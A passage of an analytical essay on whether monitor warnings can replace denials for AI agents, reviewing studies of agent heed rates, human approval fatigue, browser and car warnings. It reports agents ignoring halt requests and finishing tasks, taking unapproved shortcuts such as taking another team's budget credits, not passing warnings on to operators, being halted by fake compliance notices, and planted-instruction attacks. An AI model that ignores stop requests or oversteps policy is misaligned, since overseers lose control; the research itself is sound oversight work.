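Simple counts of overrides can also help identify faulty warnings. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023 even though nobody had changed its code. One cause was that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so staff practice no longer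 matched the assumptions built into the alert. A rule for a coding agent could become outdated in the same way when a team changes how it releases software.

When a company blocks an action, it can record any appeal, but it can't observe how the action would have turned out. If it only warns an agent against deleting a branch and the agent goes ahead, someone can later check whether the branch was needed. Logging the action without a warning would provide the same evidence about the outcome, but an override adds the recipient's reason for disagreeing.

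That reason is often worthless. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of more than 4.2 million overrides. When they typed a reason, 68% of the entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC". An AI agent would probably give a fluent explanation every time, but it could be just as uninformative, because a language model can write a plausible justification for a bad action as easily as for a good one. The agent's comments would also lack the anger that made human comments useful to the maintainers. The maintainers would have to check the agent's reasons against the outcome, for example by confirming that the branch it called "already merged" had been merged.

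### Where a warning is enough

The quality of an override depends on how carefully the recipient considers the warning. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that examined harm to patients reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. A warning is no better than a log entry if it goes to a programmer who is asleep while the agent works overnight, or to an agent that an attacker has already misled.

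Learning from overrides is also acceptable only when the mistakes are tolerable. If a user ignores a correct warning about a force push, a colleague may still have a copy of the overwritten work, and the team can tighten the rule. If an agent publishes a customer's medical records, the team learns just as much about its rule, but the customer can't make the records private again.

The case for a warning that never becomes a denial is therefore strongest when someone can undo the action, its safety depends on facts unavailable to the monitor, and the recipient has the time and knowledge to judge it. Examples include deleting an old branch when the server keeps a backup and the user is at the keyboard, or installing an unfamiliar software package in a disposable test environment. A warning is not enough for sending passwords to an unknown address, because nobody can reverse it and hardly any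 context would justify it. Nor is it enough for deleting the only copy of a database while nobody is watching. That deletion might be legitimate, but it can wait until a person confirms it.

Sometimes the work can't wait. In Strom's trial, giving both drugs could cause bleeding, and withholding one could lead to a clot or an infection, so neither option was safe by default. An agent managing a failing server may face a similar choice if restarting it would lose data and leaving it alone would cut off a hospital's phone lines. A monitor for such cases needs a quick route to someone who can decide. Its designers also have to compare the harm of a wrong denial with the harm of a wrong permission before they choose what happens if nobody answers.

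## Whether AI agents change course when warned

Whether a warning can replace a denial depends on its heed rate, the share of harmful actions it prevents. A researcher could measure this by giving an agent the same risky tasks with and without the warning, leaving it free to proceed in both cases, and counting the harmful actions. If 100 runs end in harm without the warning and 30 with it, the heed rate is 70%.

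Few experiments directly test whether AI agents change course when warned, and Wang's comparison of enforcement on and off does not. Other researchers have tried notices on servers, requests to stop, reminders of company rules, and checks on an agent's code. Agents ignored every message in some of these tests and obeyed every one in others.

### Orders and advice on a server

An agent often logs in to a server with a person's credentials, so the server can't tell the two apart. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard line of text that a server would show to anyone who connects. It is modeled on robots.txt, the file in which website owners ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages, and nothing enforces either one. The line contains a directive. After "deny", an agent should disconnect and tell its operator. After "throttle", it should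 continue slowly, and after "warn", it may continue but should acknowledge the notice.

Munirathinam asked agents to connect to a server and report its free disk space. The task was harmless, so the notice was the only reason to stop. The versions of the notice differed only in their directive. Five models attempted the task 20 times with each version and 20 times with no notice.

Four of the five models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials after a "deny" notice. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. Llama-3.3-70B mostly produced garbled output. It registered the notice in only three trials and withdrew in none of them. Without a notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 trials.

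No agent withdrew in any of the 176 trials in which it saw a "throttle" or "warn" notice, so the agents were responding to the directive itself and not just to an official-looking line of text. "Throttle" had no measurable effect, but the task often took only one command, which left little to slow down.

No agent acknowledged a "warn" notice in any of 100 trials. In 12 of them, Llama did not register the notice. In the rest, the agents read the notice, did the task and never mentioned the notice to the operator. A company that wants a person to see a warning should therefore send it to that person rather than rely on the agent to pass it on.

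An agent may disregard a notice when told that it has the operator's permission. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told the agents in the prompt that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then withdrew in only one of five trials, down from five of five. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time. So did Claude Code in both of its trials, treating the server's own policy as more authoritative than a claim in the prompt. GPT-4o may have been right to continue, since an owner can make exceptions, but an agent that accepts any claim of permission is easy to mislead.

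### Requests to stop in the middle of a task

Munirathinam also tested a "halt" request on agents that had already started work. The agent had to check a server's disk, memory, running time and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no more commands. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

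GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. On average they issued about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. They never mentioned the request when it was in the command's output. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 runs, but only after finishing the task.

In the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the request was in the command's output. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The request's placement therefore can't explain the failures by itself.

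A halt request in a command's output closely resembles an instruction planted by an attacker, and Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could send the same text to manipulate an agent. Developers train models to give such text less authority, so an agent that ignores it may be behaving as intended. That training doesn't explain the runs in which the request came through the conversation and the agents acknowledged it but carried on.

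The remaining commands only read information, so carrying on did no damage. Munirathinam's measure doesn't distinguish an agent that finishes with two harmless commands from one that defies the request. Agents might stop more readily if the remaining steps were dangerous, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

In a further test, six models worked on a simulated task and received a line asking them to halt. The request alone stopped 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 of 20. The agents took 195 more actions after receiving the request. When the software running the agent looked for the halt line and ended the run itself, all 120 runs stopped. The design guarantees this result because the agent never gets another turn, so it confirms only that the software worked. The software stopped none of the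 60 runs that contained no halt line.

Most of these models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, was tested only in the simulated task.

### Rules in the prompt

A company can also state its rules in the agent's prompt before the work begins. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measures how much this helps when a user innocently asks for something that breaks a rule. In one case, the user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file is a planning document with pay guidance that only HR staff and managers may see, but neither its name nor its contents are marked as restricted.

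Five models each attempted 60 risky tasks of this kind, and humans reviewed every run. The prompt gave general rules, and the agents still couldn't look up which files or people the rules applied to.

| Model | Violations without the rules | Violations with the rules | Implied heed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 69% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 68% |
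| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 14% |
| All five | 286 of 300 | 122 of 300 | 57% |

A monitor's warning might do better than these general rules, because it could name the restricted file. Wu and Gong did not test such a warning, but they built a checker with access to the missing facts. It identified 267 of 304 violations and wrongly flagged only five harmless runs. Their prompt told the agents to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably made violations more common. Wu and Gong did not report how often the rules made agents refuse harmless requests.

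According to the corrected formula for Wang's attacks, a warning that the model heeds 72% of the time would reduce attack success from 48.3% to about 24%, while one that it heeds 14% of the time would reduce it only to about 44%. The comparison is rough because Wang's attacks were deliberate and Wu and Gong's users meant no harm, but it shows how much a warning's value depends on the model that receives it.

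### Reminders of a rule the agent has already seen

Agents sometimes break rules they have read. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service within its budget. It can reduce usage or request more money, but it can also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

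The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some in which the policy allowed it. Shortcuts rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210 when the researchers made the official procedure impossible to complete. Describing the task as critical made no difference.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 of the 86 cases from the records. In 69 of them, the agent had opened the policy or another document stating the limit before it took the shortcut, though this doesn't prove that the agent understood the document. In 74 cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

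A follow-up experiment repeated the version with the blocked procedure on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, using two Gemini models that accounted for two-thirds of all the cases. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder of the policy and in 4 of 18 with one, which implies a heed rate of about 69%. The sample is small, so the true shortcut rate with a reminder could plausibly be between about 9% and 45%.

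Two other changes also reduced the number to 4 of 18: stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was blocked. The second change isn't a warning, but it gave the agent an honest way to finish, and a monitor could do the same by including that option in its warning.

Models again differed when the budget task could not be completed honestly. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, so they had no shortcuts for a warning to prevent on these tasks.

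### A block that gives way when the agent insists

Elkoussy and Perez tested a response between a warning and a denial. Their rules covered which tools the agent had to call, in what order and how often. In the first of three settings, nothing intervened when the agent broke a rule. In the second, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and explained why, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the software also blocked such calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

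Each of the seven models completed 360 runs in each setting. The scores below are the average share of rules that a run satisfied, with rules weighted by importance.

| Model | No enforcement | Block that gives way | Termination after repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
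| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |

The block that gave way raised the scores of five models, and the average of all seven rose from 76% to 85%. With termination, the average was 75%. The paper's text describes termination as the worst setting for four models, but in these figures it is the worst for three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

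Termination did badly because an agent can't correct its mistakes after its run has ended. The agent also never reaches the later steps, so rules that require those steps count as broken. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained most from being allowed to continue, which suggests it could often correct a mistake once the software had pointed it out. Ending such a model's run after repeated violations stops it from finishing work it could have completed properly.

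In the setting that allowed overrides, the agents repeated the blocked call after only 2.4% of about 135,000 blocks. They most often repeated calls with the wrong arguments (4.1%) and least often repeated calls to the wrong tool for a branch of the procedure (0.2%).

Elkoussy and Perez counted an agent as having listened to a block if it did anything other than repeat the same call, even if its next call also broke a rule. Their figure of nearly 98% is therefore not a true heed rate. One model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, accounts for about 96,000 of the blocks, or some 267 per run, so it probably often replaced one forbidden call with another. A block also stops the action, so an agent has to try again to override it, whereas it can ignore a warning by carrying on.

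Greater compliance did not always lead to more correct answers. With the block that gave way, five of the seven models gave fewer correct answers than with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 94% correct to 71%, probably because it had been reaching the right answers by a method the rules did not allow. Gemma-4-31B, however, improved from 51% to 91%. Five models gave the fewest correct answers under termination.

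### The same checks as advice and as gates

The cleanest comparison of advice with enforcement comes from software repair. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs using three checks. The first uses the failing test to pick out the three most suspicious pieces of code. The second checks that the proposed fix compiles, and the third reruns the failing test before the agent moves on to the full set of tests.

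When the checks act as gates, the agent must pass them before it can go on to the next stage. When they are advisory, it receives the same results but may go on regardless. Meng and colleagues ran both versions on 300 coding tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and averaged the results of three runs.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No checks | 68.3% |
| Checks as advice | 72.7% |
| Checks as gates | 81.0% |

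Advice produced an improvement of 4.4 percentage points, about a third of the 12.7 points that gates produced. It also cost more, at 3.4 cents per task compared with 1 cent for gates. The agent solved 42 tasks only with gates, but 11 others only with advice.

These figures measure the quality of the repairs, not safety. A fix that fails its test hasn't lost anyone's data. Test results are also more reliable evidence than most safety flags, so a gate based on them seldom stops good work. Besides blocking fixes, the gates sent the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere after repeated failures, which accounts for part of the gain. This makes them more like a recoverable denial than a final one.

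### Warnings about planted instructions

Putting a general warning in the prompt takes fewer resources than auto mode's warnings on individual pages and files. *CARI* (2026) tested a general warning on coding agents that encountered malicious instructions in tool outputs, failed tests and error messages. The prompt told the agents that such text might be misleading or unsafe and to reject harmful requests.

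With this general warning, about 95% of the attacks still succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% against GPT-5.4-mini. A stricter policy that listed forbidden kinds of action, such as reading secrets or sending data out, reduced these rates to 6% and 11%. But under the stricter policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 61% of the harmless tasks, down from 100% with the general warning, and GPT-5.4-mini completed only 21%, down from 89%.

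*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found almost no effect from a guardrail in the prompt of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. The most effective kind of attack succeeded about 46% of the time with the guardrail and 50% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. A warning attached to one suspicious page might work better than general warnings like this one, because it would identify the text the agent should distrust.

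### False warnings that stop legitimate work

Agents can also heed warnings too readily. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave agents legitimate tasks and placed a fake notice of an urgent compliance hold in text that an outsider could have written, such as the body of a document. The company's official records showed no hold. Xiao counted how often an agent that could complete the ordinary version of a task failed when the fake notice was present. Each model attempted each of 51 tasks twice, once with its normal prompt and once with an added instruction to put caution first.

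| Model | Stopped by the fake notice, normal prompt | Stopped by the fake notice, told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

A company that tells its agents to be careful so that they heed more warnings may therefore make them easy to obstruct. Testing the agents only on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal the problem. Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the tasks that had no fake notice with each prompt.

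Xiao then told the agents to check any claimed risk against official records before stopping, and labelled each piece of text by how far the agent should trust it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed all 15 document tasks with fake notices, compared with 27% when it was only told to be cautious. Gemini 3 Flash also completed them all, up from 13%, and GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 73%. Xiao supplied the correct labels, but in a real deployment the software running the agent would have to add them. An attacker who could change the official records could also still stop the work.

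Xiao also compared two descriptions of a real restriction, a legal hold that should have stopped the agent from distributing a document. One was worded as a warning and the other only stated the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back in all seven tasks after the warning and in none after the facts. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the facts, and Gemini 3 Flash held back 43% and 14% of the time. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared in a second set of seven tasks about publishing.

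This evidence is thin, but it bears on Anthropic's advice to write hook notes as statements of fact. A factual note may avoid triggering Claude's defences against planted instructions but still fail to change what the agent does. Whoever writes the note should test it both as a statement of fact and as an instruction on the model that will receive it.

### Concerns raised within a team of agents

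Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, which raises the question of who should act on a warning. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both.

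Teams chose to save money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, although Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend across all their tasks.

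Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. In a team, agents were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. This can be sensible for a single programmer, because developers train agents to stay within their assignment.

Several remedies that resemble warnings did not reliably help. One required programmers to report any safety concern to the project manager. Another gave the team a group chat, which helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Requiring a reviewer to approve each piece of work also failed to close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

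The most effective approach was to have the project manager write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file. A monitor's warning to a team should probably go to an agent with similar authority. The evidence for this is indirect, because the agents in these experiments discovered the problems themselves, without a monitor's warning. All five models were also Anthropic's.

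### Why the results differ so much

Agents may ignore some warnings partly because obeying would mean leaving a task unfinished, which isn't the case when they leave a server at the login stage. This would explain why GPT-4o-mini obeyed every "deny" notice but no halt request, and why agents took more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked. But no experiment changed only the timing of the warning. Munirathinam's "deny" and "halt" tests also used different messages and tasks, so the effect of timing could be smaller than it looks.

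An agent that ignores warnings in its tools' output can't be stopped by an attacker's fake warning, but it will also ignore real ones. The software running the agent can avoid this problem by delivering the monitor's warnings through a separate channel that people who write web pages and documents can't write to. The agent would then have good reason to trust the warnings, but it might still not obey them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for example, acknowledged a request to halt and finished the job anyway.

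No model obeyed warnings consistently. Of the four models that reliably registered the "deny" notice, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least likely to withdraw but by far the most likely to stop mid-task. Gemini 3 Flash was the least affected by fake warnings under its normal prompt and the most affected when told to be cautious. A good result on one kind of warning therefore does little to predict how the same model will respond to another, and results from older models are even less useful for predicting how current ones will respond.

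A company that wants to rely on warnings has to measure how often its own agent heeds them. It could build risky tasks in a test environment, show the warning in a random half of the runs, and count both the harmful actions and the harmless tasks that the agent abandoned. To distinguish a warning that the agent heeds 60% of the time from one that it heeds 80% of the time, the company would need roughly 80 runs with each warning, even if the agent always did the harmful thing when nobody warned it. If the agent did so in only 5% of unwarned runs, the company would need about 2,300 runs with each warning. Ordinary work would rarely supply enough cases, so the test tasks have to make the harmful action tempting. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

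## Whether people change course when warned

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command at an approval prompt. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the dangerous command had no effect. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

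| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

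Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

The study has other limits. Anthropic makes the product that did better. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic gives no refusal rates for the harmless prompts in these sessions, so the comparison leaves out mistaken refusals.

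The prompt also contained no warning. It had the same form as all the earlier permission prompts, so the 13.6% measures how often people spot danger unaided. If a monitor had flagged the command and explained why, many more people might have refused.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

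Surveys suggest that many people know they don't read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than reported.

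Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code are about as likely as other developers to approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the commands, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

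Hearing about past problems didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but it gives companies little reason to expect that telling staff about past accidents will make them read prompts.

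### Asking less often, or about the whole plan

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and it concerns something they have an opinion about. Similarly, in the survey of 203 developers, about 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

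This suggests asking the user fewer questions, each about the task as a whole. If the agent in the branch deletion had first written "I will delete these branches from the shared server", the user would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have repeated the user's own words without revealing the mistake. Plans also can't cover commands that the agent comes up with later, for example after an upload fails.

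Users may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or because they want to add a step, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. Nobody has planted a dangerous step in a plan and a dangerous command in a prompt and compared how often people catch each.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can be less safe than sending fewer. It used real scored actions but simulated the human. The figures from Anthropic's testers illustrate how this could happen. If users refuse 5% of dangerous commands when they answer every prompt in a long session, but 17% when they see only a few prompts, a monitor that selects which actions to ask about could miss most of the dangerous ones and still lead to more refusals of dangerous commands. It would break even at a recall of 29% (0.05 ÷ 0.17), provided that the number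 of prompts really causes the decline.

An experiment with people gives less support. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

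One group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Overstepping actions blocked |
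|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Asked about the ten a model selected | 10 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people refuse more. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting prompts could still help in a long coding session.

The standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 133 of 199 overstepping actions. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups are not perfectly comparable.

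All three groups refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed in almost every way, and some of those differences probably affected the refusal rates. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the participants' only job was to supervise, and more than a third of the actions overstepped. Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones while working on something else. Yan's participants were also selective. When prompted for every action, 79% refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

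### Comments on code

Automated code review is another source of advisory signals. A model reads a proposed change and comments on possible bugs, but usually doesn't block the merge. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the reviewer that OpenAI uses for all of its own code. Code authors respond to its comments with a code change in 52.7% of cases. For changes written entirely by Codex, the figure is 46%.

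OpenAI chose precision over recall for this reviewer. It accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers would trust the comments it did make, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing ten minutes. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. Every comment takes time to check, so even a correct one can waste more time than it saves if it only points out a typo in a private notebook.

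OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Automated checks can be oversensitive during training because no developer has to read their false alarms.

Earlier tools had much less effect. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, traced 4,486 comments from four AI review tools on GitHub. Depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments led to a change, compared with 60% of human reviewers' comments in the same projects. Developers often had nothing to act on, because about 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion.

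*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 comments from newer tools. People marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because anyone working on the change can mark a comment as resolved without altering the code.

Their analysis of the unresolved comments helps explain why people decline warnings. They read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114 of these, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In the other 356, developers said the code was deliberate in 112 cases and the comment was wrong in 67. Many of the ignored comments may therefore have described the code correctly but missed the reason for it, as happened with the drug alerts that doctors were right to override.

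The share of review comments that lead to a change doesn't measure how often developers heed warnings they should heed. If half of a reviewer's comments are mistaken or unimportant, developers who judged every comment correctly would act on only half of them.

### Passive and interrupting browser warnings

Browser warnings allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers have shown people different warnings about the same danger. In a phishing attack, a message lures someone to a fake website that steals their login details. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) told 60 people that the study was about online shopping. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake email that seemed to come from Amazon or eBay. Each participant's browser determined what they saw after clicking the link.

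| Warning | Opened a fake site | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 9 | 9 |

The interrupting warnings made people choose between leaving and continuing. Egelman and colleagues report that 79% of people heeded them, although the counts in their table give 30 of 39, or 77%. The passive warning was a small box that offered no choice, and it did no better than showing no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and the next keystroke dismissed it if the person was already typing. Six of the ten people in that group missed it at least once this way.

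These groups were small, and participants were grouped by the browser they already used. An experimenter also sat behind each participant, which may have encouraged caution. But *Alice in Warningland*, a much larger study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, found that people heed such warnings in ordinary life too. It used data from more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

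The same people more often ignored warnings about a problem with a site's security certificate. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reports that, in that study, Firefox users clicked through 33% of these warnings and Chrome users 70%. Certificate warnings often appear because the operator of a harmless site was careless, so many of the users who clicked through may have judged correctly. The study counted clicks, which don't show whether a user judged correctly or made a mistake.

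In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar range of warnings on 303 people using AI agents. Each person did tasks such as choosing a job candidate while an attack distorted the agent's work, for instance through a hidden note in a CV. One group saw a general notice at the start, a second saw a small reminder beside every reply, and a third got a dialog that stopped their work when the output looked suspicious.

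Afterwards, 8.6% of the first group said they had noticed anything odd or were unsure, compared with 20% of the second and 25% of the third. Noticing a problem is easier than acting on it, so these figures may overstate how many people the warnings protected. The group sizes reported in the results (183, 60 and 60) also conflict with those in the method description (101, 103 and 99). If the second and third groups had 60 people each, only three more people gave one of these answers with the dialog than with the reminder. Li and colleagues offer reasonable support for repeating a warning, but not for choosing an interrupting dialog over a reminder.

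### Collision warnings and automatic brakes

Cars allow a comparison between warning people and acting for them. Forward collision warning alerts the driver that the car is about to hit the one in front, while automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014 to compare cars that had one of these optional systems with the same models sold without it.

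| System | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer rear-end crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Low-speed automatic braking, no warning | 43% | 45% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

The warning alone clearly helped, but adding automatic braking nearly doubled the reduction in crashes and almost tripled the reduction in crashes with injuries. Even automatic braking that worked only up to 19 miles an hour, with no warning first, did better than a warning alone.

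These figures give a rough upper limit on the heed rate. A system can't prevent a crash it doesn't detect, so the combined system must have detected at least half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. If the warning-only cars detected danger equally well, their drivers avoided at most 54% of the crashes they were warned about (27 ÷ 50), and at most 36% of those that would have caused injuries. But the cars came partly from different manufacturers, so their sensors may not have been equally good.

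Later results for the combined system are similar. Occupational Health & Safety's *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (2018) reports that General Motors cars with both features had 43% fewer rear-end crashes than the same models with neither, and 64% fewer with injuries. People who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, which would make all of these systems look more effective than they are, but it wouldn't easily explain why automatic braking reduces crashes more than warnings do.

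Automatic brakes work better than warnings partly because they act faster than drivers. A driver who heeds a warning may still brake too late, but an approval prompt pauses the agent until the user decides. The comparison with cars therefore fits best when the agent keeps working after the warning.

### Habituation, false alarms and trust in silence

People stop responding to warnings for at least two reasons, which need different remedies. One is habituation, in which people stop taking in a message because they have seen it so often. This can happen even if every message is correct. In the phishing experiment, people who recognised the warning were less likely to read it in full (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). Internet Explorer used a similar-looking page for certificate problems. Half the people who saw its interrupting warning thought they had seen it before,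 compared with a fifth of those using Firefox. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those."

The other reason is mistrust, which grows with the share of warnings that turn out to be false. All but three of the people who ignored a phishing warning said they didn't trust it, and the correlation between trusting and obeying was 0.76. One recalled that every earlier warning of this kind had been false. People who ignore a warning may say afterwards that they distrusted it, so the correlation probably overstates how much trust mattered.

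Showing fewer prompts reduces habituation, but reducing mistrust requires better precision. Routine approval prompts cause both problems because they appear constantly and almost never concern anything harmful. A monitor does better, but perhaps not by enough. When one action in a thousand was harmful, the hypothetical monitor's precision was only about 7%, so its user would soon learn that nearly all its flags were wrong.

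Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is how people respond to an alarm, from reliance, which is how they behave when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. A monitor that rarely misses anything encourages reliance, so people stop looking for danger themselves and have no defence when it does miss something. OpenAI worries that teams could start to treat a review without comments from its code reviewer as a guarantee. That mistake is more harmful because OpenAI favours precision, and a reviewer that comments only when it is confident leaves more bugs unmentioned.

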